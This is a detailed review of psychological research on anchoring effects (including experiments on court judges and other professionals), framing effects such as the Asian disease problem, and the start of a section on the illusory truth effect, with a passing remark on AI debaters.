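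Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, ran three more replications of Epley and Gilovich's work with 657 people in total. Anchoring was robust, but they found no evidence that warnings changed it for either type of anchor. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists a 2021 attempt by Kroworsch and colleagues, who concluded that they had evidence against an effect of warnings on self-generated anchors, rather than just a non-significant result.

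The other half of the claim, that warnings do not help with supplied anchors, has held up. For example, Smith and Norris asked people whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920, and then in what year it was invented. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was small (*d* of about 0.09) and not significant. With nearly 600 people, a true difference larger than about 0.25 is unlikely.

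The two studies used different warnings, which may explain why this result appears to conflict with the sizeable reductions in Wilson and colleagues' averages. Smith and Norris described an estate agent who thinks of the price of the last house she valued, and explained that this could make her estimate too high or too low. Their participants learned that anchoring exists but not which way it would push any particular answer. Wilson and colleagues told most of their groups that the number would raise their estimates. Wilson and Brekke's conditions suggest that people may need to know at least the direction of the bias before they can correct for it. If so, a vague warning would do nothing and a precise one might remove part of the effect. Nobody has shown this directly, and the evidence that a precise warning helps still comes from a few groups of 45 students.

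### Numbers that people know to be random

Telling people that an anchor is irrelevant might help for a reason that has little to do with self-control. People may suppose that an experimenter would not mention a number unless it had some bearing on the answer. If so, it is reasonable for them to move towards it, and they should stop when they find out that the number is random. Experiments with random numbers remove that explanation. Chapman and Johnson describe one in which people considered a number based on their own phone number, then estimated the year in which Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe.

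People's opinion of an anchor is a poor guide to its influence on them. In two experiments, Chapman and Johnson asked participants whether they had found a randomly generated anchor informative. Those who said yes showed a stronger anchoring effect than those who said no in one experiment and a weaker effect in the other. In both experiments, the anchor had a significant effect on people who called it uninformative.

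Randomness may matter more when people are deciding what something is worth to them. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy various products for that amount and then stated the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered considerably more. The result attracted attention in economics because it implied that people's valuations might be largely arbitrary.

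Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) combined 53 studies of how anchors affect what people would pay or accept for an item, and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than early studies had reported. Anchors that were not random had larger effects, and paying people made no discernible difference. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an openly random price, then asked for the lowest price they would accept. In a large sample, the random price did not influence their valuations.

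The Nairobi experiment shows that knowing an anchor is random does not always protect people from it. Its students knew that their anchors came from their phone numbers and still moved about halfway towards them. Theo Offerman co-wrote both that paper and the one about wine, so different research traditions probably do not explain the contrast. Knowledge of the subject may explain it, since people have some idea of what a bottle of wine is worth to them, but almost nobody knows how long light takes to reach Jupiter. Knowledge also protected some of Wilson and colleagues' students.

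When a number might be informative, people can learn from a warning that they should not treat it as a hint. People who have watched the wheel spin or worked out the anchor from their own phone number already know this, so a warning can only prompt them to correct for whatever effect remains.

### Pooling fifty years of experiments

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (2026) is a meta-analysis that allows these influences to be compared across the whole literature. It combines 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect is *g* = 0.825, which means that a random person who saw the high anchor gives a higher estimate than a random person who saw the low one about 72% of the time. The effect stays large after several corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

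The effects behind this average vary widely, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, in studies that used random numbers as anchors, paid people for accuracy or tried to debias them.

Such comparisons cannot show that these features cause the difference, because studies that pay people may differ from unpaid ones in other ways. Economists, for example, usually pay their participants and often study prices, for which anchoring tends to be weaker. Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the features within one experiment and assigning people to them at random. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes a preregistered experiment of this kind with 1,968 people. An earlier paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reported the meta-analysis and the metastudy together and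 noted that their findings on payment conflicted.

| Feature | Meta-analysis of past studies | Metastudy with random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Random or less informative anchors | Smaller effect or none | Smaller effect |
| Payment for accuracy | Smaller effect or none | Little or no difference |
| Debiasing | Smaller effect or none | Smaller effect |
| Information about direction | Smaller effect or none | Little or no difference |
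| More knowledge of the subject | Smaller effect or none | Smaller effect |

On payment, the metastudy deserves more weight because it used random assignment and agrees with the results from Nairobi, the meta-analysis of valuations and most of the early experiments. The row on direction is harder to interpret. It probably refers to telling people whether the true answer is above or below the anchor, which is a hint about the answer rather than a warning about which way the anchor pushes. If so, the result still casts doubt on the idea that people would resist anchors if they knew the direction, since even the more useful kind of information made little difference.

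The metastudy also found that anchoring was stronger when people had to keep something else in mind. It concludes that the overall pattern best fits adjustment theories and theories in which anchors have more influence when people are less certain, and that it fits selective accessibility less well. Several of the results above are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Röseler and colleagues found no effect of a second task in their 2024 replications, and their later experiments on time limits gave evidence against insufficient adjustment. If people do adjust from anchors, distraction may make them adjust less, but payment does not seem to make them adjust more.

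Both studies found that debiasing reduced anchoring, but neither abstract defines debiasing, so the reduction may not have come from warnings. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* cites work on warnings by Wilson and colleagues and by Epley and Gilovich, but it also cites an experiment by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), who reduced anchoring by having people consider the opposite. Chapman and Johnson had earlier found, similarly, that people who thought of a reason against the anchor's implication showed less anchoring than a control group, while people who thought of a reason in its favour showed no more than the control group.

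Prompts to think of contrary reasons have reduced anchoring in more than one laboratory, but a general warning made almost no difference in the largest replications. Thorsteinson (2021) similarly found that, in negotiation, people who knew a precise opening offer was a tactic were no less influenced by it. An average across debiasing methods could therefore be positive even if warnings did nothing, so the pooled result is weak evidence that pointing out an anchor helps.

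## Anchoring in the judgments of court judges and other professionals

Knowledge of a subject seems to reduce anchoring, but professionals who set prices or prison sentences for a living are still susceptible to it. In most experiments with estate agents, lawyers, arbitrators and court judges, their answers moved towards the anchor.

The estate agents mentioned earlier took part in a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale. According to Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, the agents read a ten-page booklet containing the information that matters for pricing a house. The booklet also gave a listing price, which was either above or below the house's actual appraisal value ($83,900 or $65,900, for example). The agents' valuations followed the listing price even though they had the other information.

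### Sentencing with loaded dice

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested legal professionals with numbers that, unlike a listing price, gave little or no information about the case. In an experiment that Englich and Mussweiler published in 2001, court judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience read a rape case file and considered a demand for a sentence of either 34 or 12 months from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who considered 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12, or about a third of a month more for each extra month demanded.

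A court judge might still have supposed that the student had some reason for the figure, so *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) used numbers that were openly random. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two of these experiments. In one, practising court judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were told that the number was random. The higher demand still led to longer sentences.

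Some participants might not have believed the instructions, so another experiment had participants throw dice to produce the number themselves. The dice were loaded to give three or nine. Participants wrote the result on their questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand, said whether it was too high or too low, and then passed sentence. When asked, 79% said the number was not relevant to their decision. A chart in The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* shows an average sentence of about five months after the low throw and eight after the high one. The chart labels these figures as years, but they must be months, because Englich reports sentences of between one and twelve months. A six-month difference in the dice therefore moved the sentences by about three months. The students in Nairobi also moved about halfway towards a number they knew was arbitrary.

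The participants who threw the dice were junior lawyers with their first experience of criminal cases, though people often retell the experiment as a story about court judges. They knew that the number was random, but not necessarily that it might still sway them.

The experiment was also small, with 52 participants. In their 2021 meta-analysis, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues calculate a *d* of 0.80 for it, but with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4. The other two experiments in the original paper had 42 and 39 participants and gave similar results.

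No direct replication of the dice experiment appears to have been published. The closest attempt tested a different study, from 2005, in which Mussweiler and Englich reported that numbers could act as anchors even when people saw them too briefly to notice. *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, by Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, reports two large preregistered experiments that failed to reproduce this. The failure has limited bearing on the dice experiment, since the lawyers saw their number clearly and compared it with the appropriate prison sentence, a procedure that has produced anchoring in many other laboratories. But it is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect until someone repeats the dice experiment with more lawyers.

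### Court judges and a meritless motion

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, ran a similar experiment with sitting US federal judges. They gave the judges an invented lawsuit and asked how much they would award the plaintiff. Federal courts can hear this type of case only if it involves more than $75,000. Some of the judges first had to rule on a motion in which the defendant argued that the claim fell short of this minimum. The motion had no merit, because the plaintiff had clearly lost far more.

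According to results quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, the 66 court judges who did not see the motion would have awarded an average of $1.25 million, and the 50 who ruled on it would have awarded $882,000, about 29% less. The effect was moderate (*d* = 0.42), and the margin of error only just excludes zero. The judges presumably already knew the $75,000 threshold, so they learned nothing new about the law from the motion and nothing credible about the case. Buck (2008) points out that the finding gives defendants' lawyers a reason to file motions they expect to lose.

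The same researchers later ran four studies with more than 600 court judges in three countries, reported in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015). The judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to give them in months rather than years, and their sentences also depended on the order in which they saw the cases. They awarded more money when they knew that the law capped damages, although a cap is not evidence of how badly a particular plaintiff was hurt. Bystranowski and colleagues put the effect of the cap at 0.46 for 112 Canadian court judges and 0.95 for 58 American ones. A plaintiff's mention of an award on a television court show also influenced the judges.

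### Pooling the legal experiments

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 effects from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Of these, 2,177 were legal professionals and the rest were laypeople, mostly acting as jurors. Some studies had a control group, while others compared a high anchor with a low one. The table gives the average *d* for each design.

| | Anchor v. no anchor | High v. low anchor |
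|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant anchors | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Potentially relevant anchors | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant anchors | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Correcting for publication bias lowers the average effects by about a third. The correction estimates how many studies with small effects are missing from the literature, and Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such estimates are approximate. The corrected effects are still clearly above zero.

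Professionals anchored less than laypeople, by 23% in one design and 11% in the other, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the results are consistent with modest protection or none. The groups also differed in their tasks as well as their training, because many of the studies of professionals asked for prison sentences, whereas mock jurors usually award damages. Bystranowski and colleagues counted 244 law students as professionals, so their analysis compares people who have studied law with people who have not, and cannot show whether experienced court judges anchor less than students.

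Englich and Mussweiler compared experienced court judges with law students, and according to Mussweiler and colleagues, both groups followed the computer science student's demand to a similar degree. But the three experiments in the 2001 paper had only 19, 44 and 16 participants, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Englich reports that experienced judges felt much more certain of their sentences than junior lawyers did. Under the flexible correction model, this confidence could make the bias worse, since people who are sure of an answer have little reason to look for a bias in it.

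Few of these experiments tested warnings, and Bystranowski and colleagues found too few studies of debiasing to analyse them as a group. They say that making people aware of anchoring has had some success in legal settings, citing a 2018 study by Stein and Drouin, but their own figures give this little support. The difference between high and low anchors was 0.25 in a condition labelled "ignore" and 0.21 in one labelled "identify", presumably the one in which people heard about the anchor. Each condition had a little over 120 people, too few to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

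### When it is reasonable to follow the number

One could defend the professionals by arguing that most of the numbers they meet at work are informative. Car buyers rarely pay the sticker price, but it is a sensible place to start. A prosecutor has legal training and knows the case, so a demand for 34 months is some evidence that the crime deserves about that long a sentence. Englich accepts that people may make such inferences but argues that anchoring also occurs without them.

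In real courts, it is difficult to separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of shared evidence. Englich cites analyses of court files in which sentences closely followed the prosecution's requests. But prosecutors and judges look at the same evidence, so their figures would agree to some extent even if the judges never heard the requests.

An informal poll from 2008 has the same problem. Organisers at an American Bar Association meeting asked judges about a teacher who had lost an arm. They told half the judges that the teacher had offered to settle for $100,000, and the other half that the offer was $10 million. According to ABA Journal's *‘Cognitive Traps’ Ensnare Judges Taking Instant Survey* (2008), most of the first group valued the pain and suffering at between $500,000 and $2 million, and most of the second group at between $1 million and $5 million. The difference could be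 due to anchoring, or to judges reasonably taking into account that a plaintiff who would accept $100,000 may know of weaknesses in the case.

If professionals follow anchors because of the information in them, relevant anchors should have much larger effects than irrelevant ones. Bystranowski and colleagues classed an anchor as relevant if it was objectively informative or if the law told people to consider it, as with awards in similar cases. They classed demands from either side as potentially relevant. Irrelevant anchors included inadmissible figures and a heckler's shout from the public gallery. In studies with a control group, relevant anchors had only slightly larger effects than irrelevant ones (0.59 against 0.52), and the difference was not significant. In the other design, relevant anchors had the smallest effect, but that figure is based on only two results.

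Experiments that vary the anchor's relevance directly support the objection more strongly. In one by Glöckner and Englich (2015), with 44 people in each comparison, judgments after high and low anchors differed by 0.74 when the anchor was irrelevant and by 1.49 when it was relevant. Taken at face value, this means that about half of the relevant anchor's effect came from the information it carried, and the rest would have occurred with a meaningless number.

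Demands far outside any sensible range also influence mock jurors. Rachlinski and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Chapman and Bornstein in which the plaintiff in a personal injury case asked for $20,000, $5 million or $1 billion, or named no figure. The awards rose with the request. Bystranowski and colleagues add that larger requests did not make people think the injury was more severe, although Englich notes that they did make people think the defendant was more likely to have caused it. Jurors therefore seem to have treated the request partly as evidence, even though a request for $1 billion is poor evidence.

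The objection is weakest against the dice, the television show and the $75,000 motion, and strongest against the listing price. Northcraft and Neale's study shows that someone who sets the listing price can manipulate professionals, but not that professionals would do better to ignore listing prices.

Englich reports that even defence lawyers, whose job is to oppose the prosecutor, move their sentencing recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without realising it. Some of this could be tactical, since a lawyer who recommends a very light sentence after a heavy demand may seem unreasonable. Englich suggests that defendants might be better off if the defence spoke first.

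### Knowing the job and knowing the quantity

Englich concludes that expertise does not reduce anchoring, while Rachlinski and colleagues say experience reduces it without eliminating it. They may disagree partly about what counts as expertise, since a person can have years of experience in a profession without knowing much about the number they have to produce.

Experience on the bench does not seem to teach judges the right number of months for a crime. Englich describes experienced court judges who all read the same case files and considered them realistic and complete. Their sentences ranged from acquittal to 15 months for shoplifting and from acquittal to five and a half years for rape.

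Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that anchors affect court judges because, although judges know that a murderer deserves a longer sentence than a shoplifter, they have no stable way of turning their sense of what someone deserves into months or dollars. Legal training may make people better at ranking cases, but an anchor affects the later step of choosing a number. Training would then offer little protection against anchoring, whereas sentencing guidelines that tie offences to numbers could offer more.

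Knowledge of the quantity itself protects against anchoring more reliably, both among Wilson and colleagues' students and in the metastudy described in the previous section. Someone who already knows roughly how many physicians work in a town can reject an ID number as a guide, but there is no such fact to know about the right sentence for a twelfth shoplifting offence.

Results from other professions fit this distinction but don't establish it. A 2006 meta-analysis of negotiation studies found that opening figures influenced professional negotiators less than amateurs, but the difference was not significant. Bystranowski and colleagues include two studies of experienced international arbitrators by Franck and others. The difference between high and low anchors was 1.75 in one study, and 0.03 and 0.36 in two comparisons from the other. People in the same profession can evidently be strongly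 affected by one anchor and hardly at all by another, so professional status alone cannot explain who is protected from anchoring.

To separate the effect of professional status from that of knowledge, researchers would have to give professionals and laypeople the same task and measure what each person already knew about the quantity. Legal studies rarely compare the two groups directly. Bystranowski and colleagues suggest telling court judges and jurors the average award in similar cases. This would give them knowledge that experience does not seem to provide, but the average would also act as an anchor.

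## Framing when people see both descriptions

A court judge who knows that a number came from dice can at least try to ignore it. Wording is harder to ignore, because a doctor who reports a risk has to describe it somehow. But a listener who suspects a framing effect can restate the facts in the opposite terms and check whether their preference changes. There is no equivalent check for an anchor.

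### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read descriptions in terms of deaths.

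| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (chosen by 72%) | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will die (78%) |

Both groups faced the same choice. If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, and a one-third chance of saving everyone is a one-third chance that nobody dies. On average, the gamble also saves 200 people and leaves 400 dead, as the sure programme does. Either option is defensible, but a person's choice should not depend on whether the outcomes are given as survivors or deaths. In this study, the wording changed the share choosing the sure programme by 50 percentage points.

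Later studies have found a smaller but reliable effect. The first Many Labs project (Klein et al., 2014) gave the problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a *d* of 0.60, roughly half the original effect. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 230 framing effects had found an average of 0.31, but it included many variants of the task. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for publication bias and got 0.52. Their method uses only significant results, so it can overestimate the average when effects vary a lot between studies, as these do.

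### Gains, losses and a curved scale

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point that feels neutral. The phrase "200 people will be saved" invites readers to start from everyone dying, so each survivor is a gain. If they read that 400 people will die, they start from everyone living, and each death is a loss.

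The second part of the theory is that people become less sensitive to gains and losses as these get larger. The difference between winning $10 and $20 feels bigger than the difference between winning $110 and $120, and the same is true of losing.

For example, suppose the value of saving some number of lives is the square root of that number. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1 and saving 600 is worth 24.5. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the sure programme looks much better. If the same curve applies to deaths, losing 400 people feels like −20 and losing 600 feels like −24.5. A two-thirds chance of losing 600 comes to −16.3, which is less bad than −20, so the gamble looks better. Any other curve that flattens as the numbers grow will rank the options in the same way.

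Prospect theory also holds that losses hurt more than equal gains please. This isn't needed to explain the framing effect, because it would make both options in the deaths version worse in the same proportion. In the theory, people also give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities. This does contribute to the effect, because it makes the gamble less attractive when it offers gains and less frightening when it threatens losses.

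Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave about 4,000 people in 19 countries the choices between gambles on which Kahneman and Tversky had based prospect theory, and most of the original patterns held. Other theories can also explain the disease problem, though. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd think people reduce the options to their gist, so the choice becomes saving some people or perhaps saving none. In their experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the gamble did not mention that nobody might be saved. Prospect theory gives that outcome a value of zero, so leaving it out should have made no difference.

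### Equivalent descriptions and different emphasis

Researchers use "framing" for two different things, and Druckman (2001) considers what each implies about citizens' competence. Equivalency framing uses logically equivalent descriptions, as in the disease problem, while emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations. For example, one newspaper might describe a planned rally by an extremist group as a matter of free speech, and another as a threat to public safety. A reader who becomes more tolerant of the rally after reading the first article has not necessarily made a mistake, because free speech is a real reason to allow it.

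Some famous examples fall between the two. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine arriving at a theatre to see a play that costs $10. Of those who imagined having lost a $10 bill on the way, 88% said they would still buy a ticket. Of those who imagined having already bought a ticket and lost it, only 46% said they would buy another. Both groups are $10 poorer, but they lost different things, and some people may think this matters.

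A surgeon's survival rate and death rate give the same information. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) asked students to choose between surgery and radiation for cancer. 27% chose radiation when they read survival rates, and 51% did when they read death rates.

### How many people still choose differently

Most framing experiments give each person only one description, so they don't show whether the same person would answer the two versions inconsistently. LeBoeuf and Shafir therefore gave 292 Princeton students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. They renamed the programmes so that students would not recognise them by name. The students also chose between two political candidates in a problem whose versions had the same policies but differed in which candidate represented the status quo.

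Tversky and Kahneman had earlier asked 205 people about a lottery described in two ways. In one, players have a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, for which they must choose in advance between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. In the other, they choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The gambles are the same, since 80% of 25% is 20%, but the first description makes the $30 feel certain.

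Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, gave 31 students nine pairs of problems in a single session, including the disease problem.

| Study | Problem | Answered the two versions differently | Of these, changed in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeBoeuf and Shafir | Disease | 28% | 75% |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir | Candidates | 38% | 57% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | Lottery | 51% | 80% |
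| Frisch | Disease | 65% | Not reported |

Frisch's figure is probably so much higher because her students rated their preference from 1 to 10, so moving from 4 to 5 would presumably count as a different answer, while LeBoeuf and Shafir's students picked a programme. The average rating in Frisch's study still moved two points towards the gamble, from 4.4 to 6.4, when the problem mentioned deaths. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that their figures for the disease problem resemble those in a 1993 study by Frisch and a 1998 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West.

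Some people who change their answer might have done so even if they had read the same question twice, because they are careless or nearly indifferent. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's disease problem, about 21% of the students changed in the direction that prospect theory predicts and 7% changed in the opposite direction. If random changes are equally likely in both directions, the wording accounts for the difference, about 14% of the students.

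The students' first answers show how people choose when they have seen only one description. Among students who read the lives-saved version first, 25% chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who read the deaths version first. Dividing the net 14% by this 32-point gap gives a remaining share of about 0.44. Nobody had told these students about framing. They had only seen the other description, and some presumably noticed.

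### Consistent answers that began with a frame

The 72% who answered consistently may still have been influenced by the framing. Someone who first read about lives saved and chose the sure programme both times, 50 minutes apart, might have chosen the gamble both times if the deaths version had come first. The percentages above imply that the second version's wording had no net effect on the students' second answers. Many of them seem to have repeated a choice that the first version's wording had influenced.

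LeBoeuf and Shafir tested this by measuring the students' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Among high scorers, 79% answered both versions of the disease problem consistently, compared with 65% of low scorers. But the wording of the first version they read swayed both groups equally, so the high scorers were apparently more consistent because they noticed that they had seen the problem before.

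In another experiment with 365 students and seven problems, LeBoeuf and Shafir asked half of the students to give reasons for their choices. The wording affected answers to every problem. Of 28 statistical tests of whether thinking harder or giving reasons changed this effect, only one was significant. It involved a choice between surgery and radiation, and the students who gave reasons were the ones who followed the wording.

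Intelligence also seems to help mainly when people see both descriptions. In a 1998 study by Stanovich and West that showed people both versions of the disease problem, those with higher cognitive ability were more likely to answer consistently. But Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which framing effects and several other biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* explains that this independence appears in between-subjects designs. In these designs each person sees only one description, so even a clever person has no inconsistency to notice.

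Tversky and Kahneman reported that framing effects in their money problems persisted when people played for real money, and that physicians and university staff also showed the effect in the disease problem.

### After people agree that the descriptions match

Pointing out a framing effect should be easier than pointing out an anchor's influence, because the critic can show both descriptions and the arithmetic that connects them. Most people accept the arithmetic. After Frisch's students had answered the disease problem, she showed them both versions together and asked whether people should treat the two situations the same way. Only 10% said that people should treat them differently. Since 65% had answered the two versions differently, at least 17 of the 31 students had broken a rule they accepted.

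Students did not always agree that two versions of a problem should get the same answer. Frisch also asked them how often they would play tennis with a painful elbow, and most said they would play more if they had paid $300 for a club membership. Economists consider this an error, because the money is gone either way. But when Frisch showed the students both versions, most said the payment *should* make a difference. She calls this a pseudo framing effect, since people who give different answers on purpose are not inconsistent by their own standards.

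People can accept that two descriptions match and still not know which of their answers to keep. In a 1984 article, Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who learned of their conflicting answers to the disease problem were typically puzzled. After rereading both versions, they still wanted the sure programme in the version about saving lives and the gamble in the version about deaths, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky did not report how many people reacted this way. LeBoeuf and Shafir describe the same difficulty and compare it to a drawing of a cube that seems to face first one way and then the other, even to viewers who know that both readings are possible.

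In other problems, a second description settles the matter. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, which 73% of people chose, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3% chose the opposite combination. But adding the amounts together gives:

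- **Popular combination:** 25% chance to win $240, 75% chance to lose $760
- **Unpopular combination:** 25% chance to win $250, 75% chance to lose $750

The unpopular combination is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined versions to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one.

People who see the combined description know what to do because it shows that one choice is better by any standard. In the disease problem, neither description is more accurate, and the arithmetic shows only that the two answers conflict. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that it is "not obvious which preferences should be abandoned" in such cases. A person could settle the conflict by deciding, on some other ground, how much risk to take with other people's lives, but knowing that the descriptions are equivalent is not enough to decide that.

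One alternative is to give both descriptions from the start, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 will die." Kühberger reported in 1995 that the framing effect disappeared when the options were described this fully, and LeBoeuf and Shafir mention that McNeil and colleagues had some success with a mixed description of medical treatments in 1988. Giving both descriptions prevents readers from getting different impressions, but it may still leave them unsure what to choose.

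### Whether the choice of words is evidence

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006) that equivalent descriptions can give listeners different information, contrary to the assumption made so far. They accept that "half full" and "half empty" describe the same amount of water, but point out that people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably infer that the glass is more likely to have been full, even though the words do not state this.

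If surgeons tend to mention deaths when a death rate is higher than usual, a patient who hears "10% of patients die" has learned that 10% may be high for this kind of operation. In that case, a patient who becomes more cautious is using evidence, and would be wrong to ignore it after a warning about framing.

This is a strong objection to treating every framing effect as an error, especially when the description concerns a single quality, such as how lean some beef is. It is less convincing for the disease problem, where each version describes both programmes in the same terms, so the wording does not obviously favour either one. The experimenters might seem to recommend the sure programme by saying that it will save people, but that hint is much vaguer than the one about the glass.

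Leakage also explains a difference between two groups of people better than it explains one person's conflicting answers. Someone who reads both descriptions in the same questionnaire can infer nothing from the writer's choice of words, because the writer has used both. The inference also depends on the speaker's motives. A salesman will call beef 75% lean whether or not it is lean compared with other beef, so a customer who knows this should learn little from the label.

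### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

David Mandel has argued that the two versions of the disease problem do not mean the same thing to most readers. Someone who says they have $10 in their wallet may mean at least $10, and people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" in the same way. The sure programme is then better than the gamble, because it saves 200 people or more, while the gamble saves 200 on average. If readers take "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400", the sure programme is worse than the gamble. The usual pattern of choices would then be a sensible response to two different problems.

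In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), Mandel reported that the framing effect disappeared when he stated that the numbers were exact and returned when he gave them an "at least" meaning. In a third experiment, most people said they had read the standard wording as "at least", and the framing effect depended strongly on their reading.

Other researchers have still found the effect with exact numbers. In a 2013 post on the Data Colada blog, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson added "exactly" to the problem and still found a clear framing effect. Chick, Reyna and Corbin reached the same conclusion in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016). Ambiguity may well contribute to the effect in some samples, but it probably does not explain all of it.

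Fisher (2017), a philosopher, discusses explaining framing effects by differences in what the sentences mean. Showing people both versions tests such explanations. If at least 200 of 600 people will live and at least 400 will die, then exactly 200 will live and exactly 400 will die, so a careful reader who compares the versions should notice that they match. Most of Frisch's students did. But this doesn't show how they had read each version on its own, so it doesn't refute Mandel. If he is right, pointing out the equivalence works partly by clearing up a misunderstanding.

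### When two sides offer rival frames

In politics, people often hear opposing sides describe the same issue differently. For a long time, framing experiments gave each person only one side's frame. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) also showed some people both. On one issue, people who read only about free speech were more willing to allow an extremist group's rally than people who read only about the risk of violence. Those who read both frames tended to choose the side that fitted their existing values, so the frames roughly cancelled out.

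On this evidence, competing frames protect people because they already have values to return to. But competition also helped with equivalent descriptions, including the disease problem, where people may have no settled view about gambling with lives. Druckman reported in 2004 that exposure to the opposite frame greatly reduced framing effects and often eliminated them. Conversation with people who had read a different frame also helped. Where framing effects survived, they made people more confident in their preferences, and so perhaps less likely to look for a bias.

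LeBoeuf and Shafir's results suggest caution in interpreting Druckman's. If people who have seen both descriptions make the same choices on average, that average doesn't show whether they have formed a stable preference or are split between two that they still feel pulled towards.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, examined when rival frames fail to cancel each other out. They first asked people how persuasive they found various arguments for and against a policy, and used the answers to classify frames as strong or weak. They then gave other people different combinations of frames about limiting urban growth and about an extremist rally. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out. A strong frame beat a weak one, and repeating the weak one did little to help it. Sometimes a weak frame pushed people towards the other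 side. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing without eliminating it.

A strong frame in this sense is one that people find persuasive, whether or not it is accurate. If the misleading side has the more persuasive frame, hearing both sides may leave listeners closer to the misleading view than to the other one. Listeners can't easily tell that this has happened, because having heard both sides may make them feel they have weighed the matter fairly.

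Timing also matters. In a later paper, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the most recent message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had deliberately formed an opinion as they read gave more weight to the first message.

Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis of 138 political framing experiments, *Real, But Limited* (2022), found medium-sized effects on attitudes and almost none on behaviour. Most of the frames in such experiments differ in emphasis, so the results are better evidence about arguments than about equivalent wordings. Druckman (2004) found that people who met the opposite description in the same session were much harder to sway with either, which is probably more relevant to two AI debaters before a judge.

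## Repetition and ease of reading as signs of truth

Restating the facts in the opposite terms can expose a framing effect. This check doesn't work for repetition, because repeating a sentence leaves its words and meaning unchanged and only makes it feel more familiar.

### From repetition to ease to "true"

Most psychologists explain the illusory truth effect through processing fluency. People take in a sentence more easily the second time because they recognise the words and have already worked out the meaning. They notice the ease but not its cause, and treat the ease as a sign that the sentence is true. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to their feelings than to the source of those feelings. They can therefore mistake the ease that comes from repetition for the ease of following a coherent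 argument.

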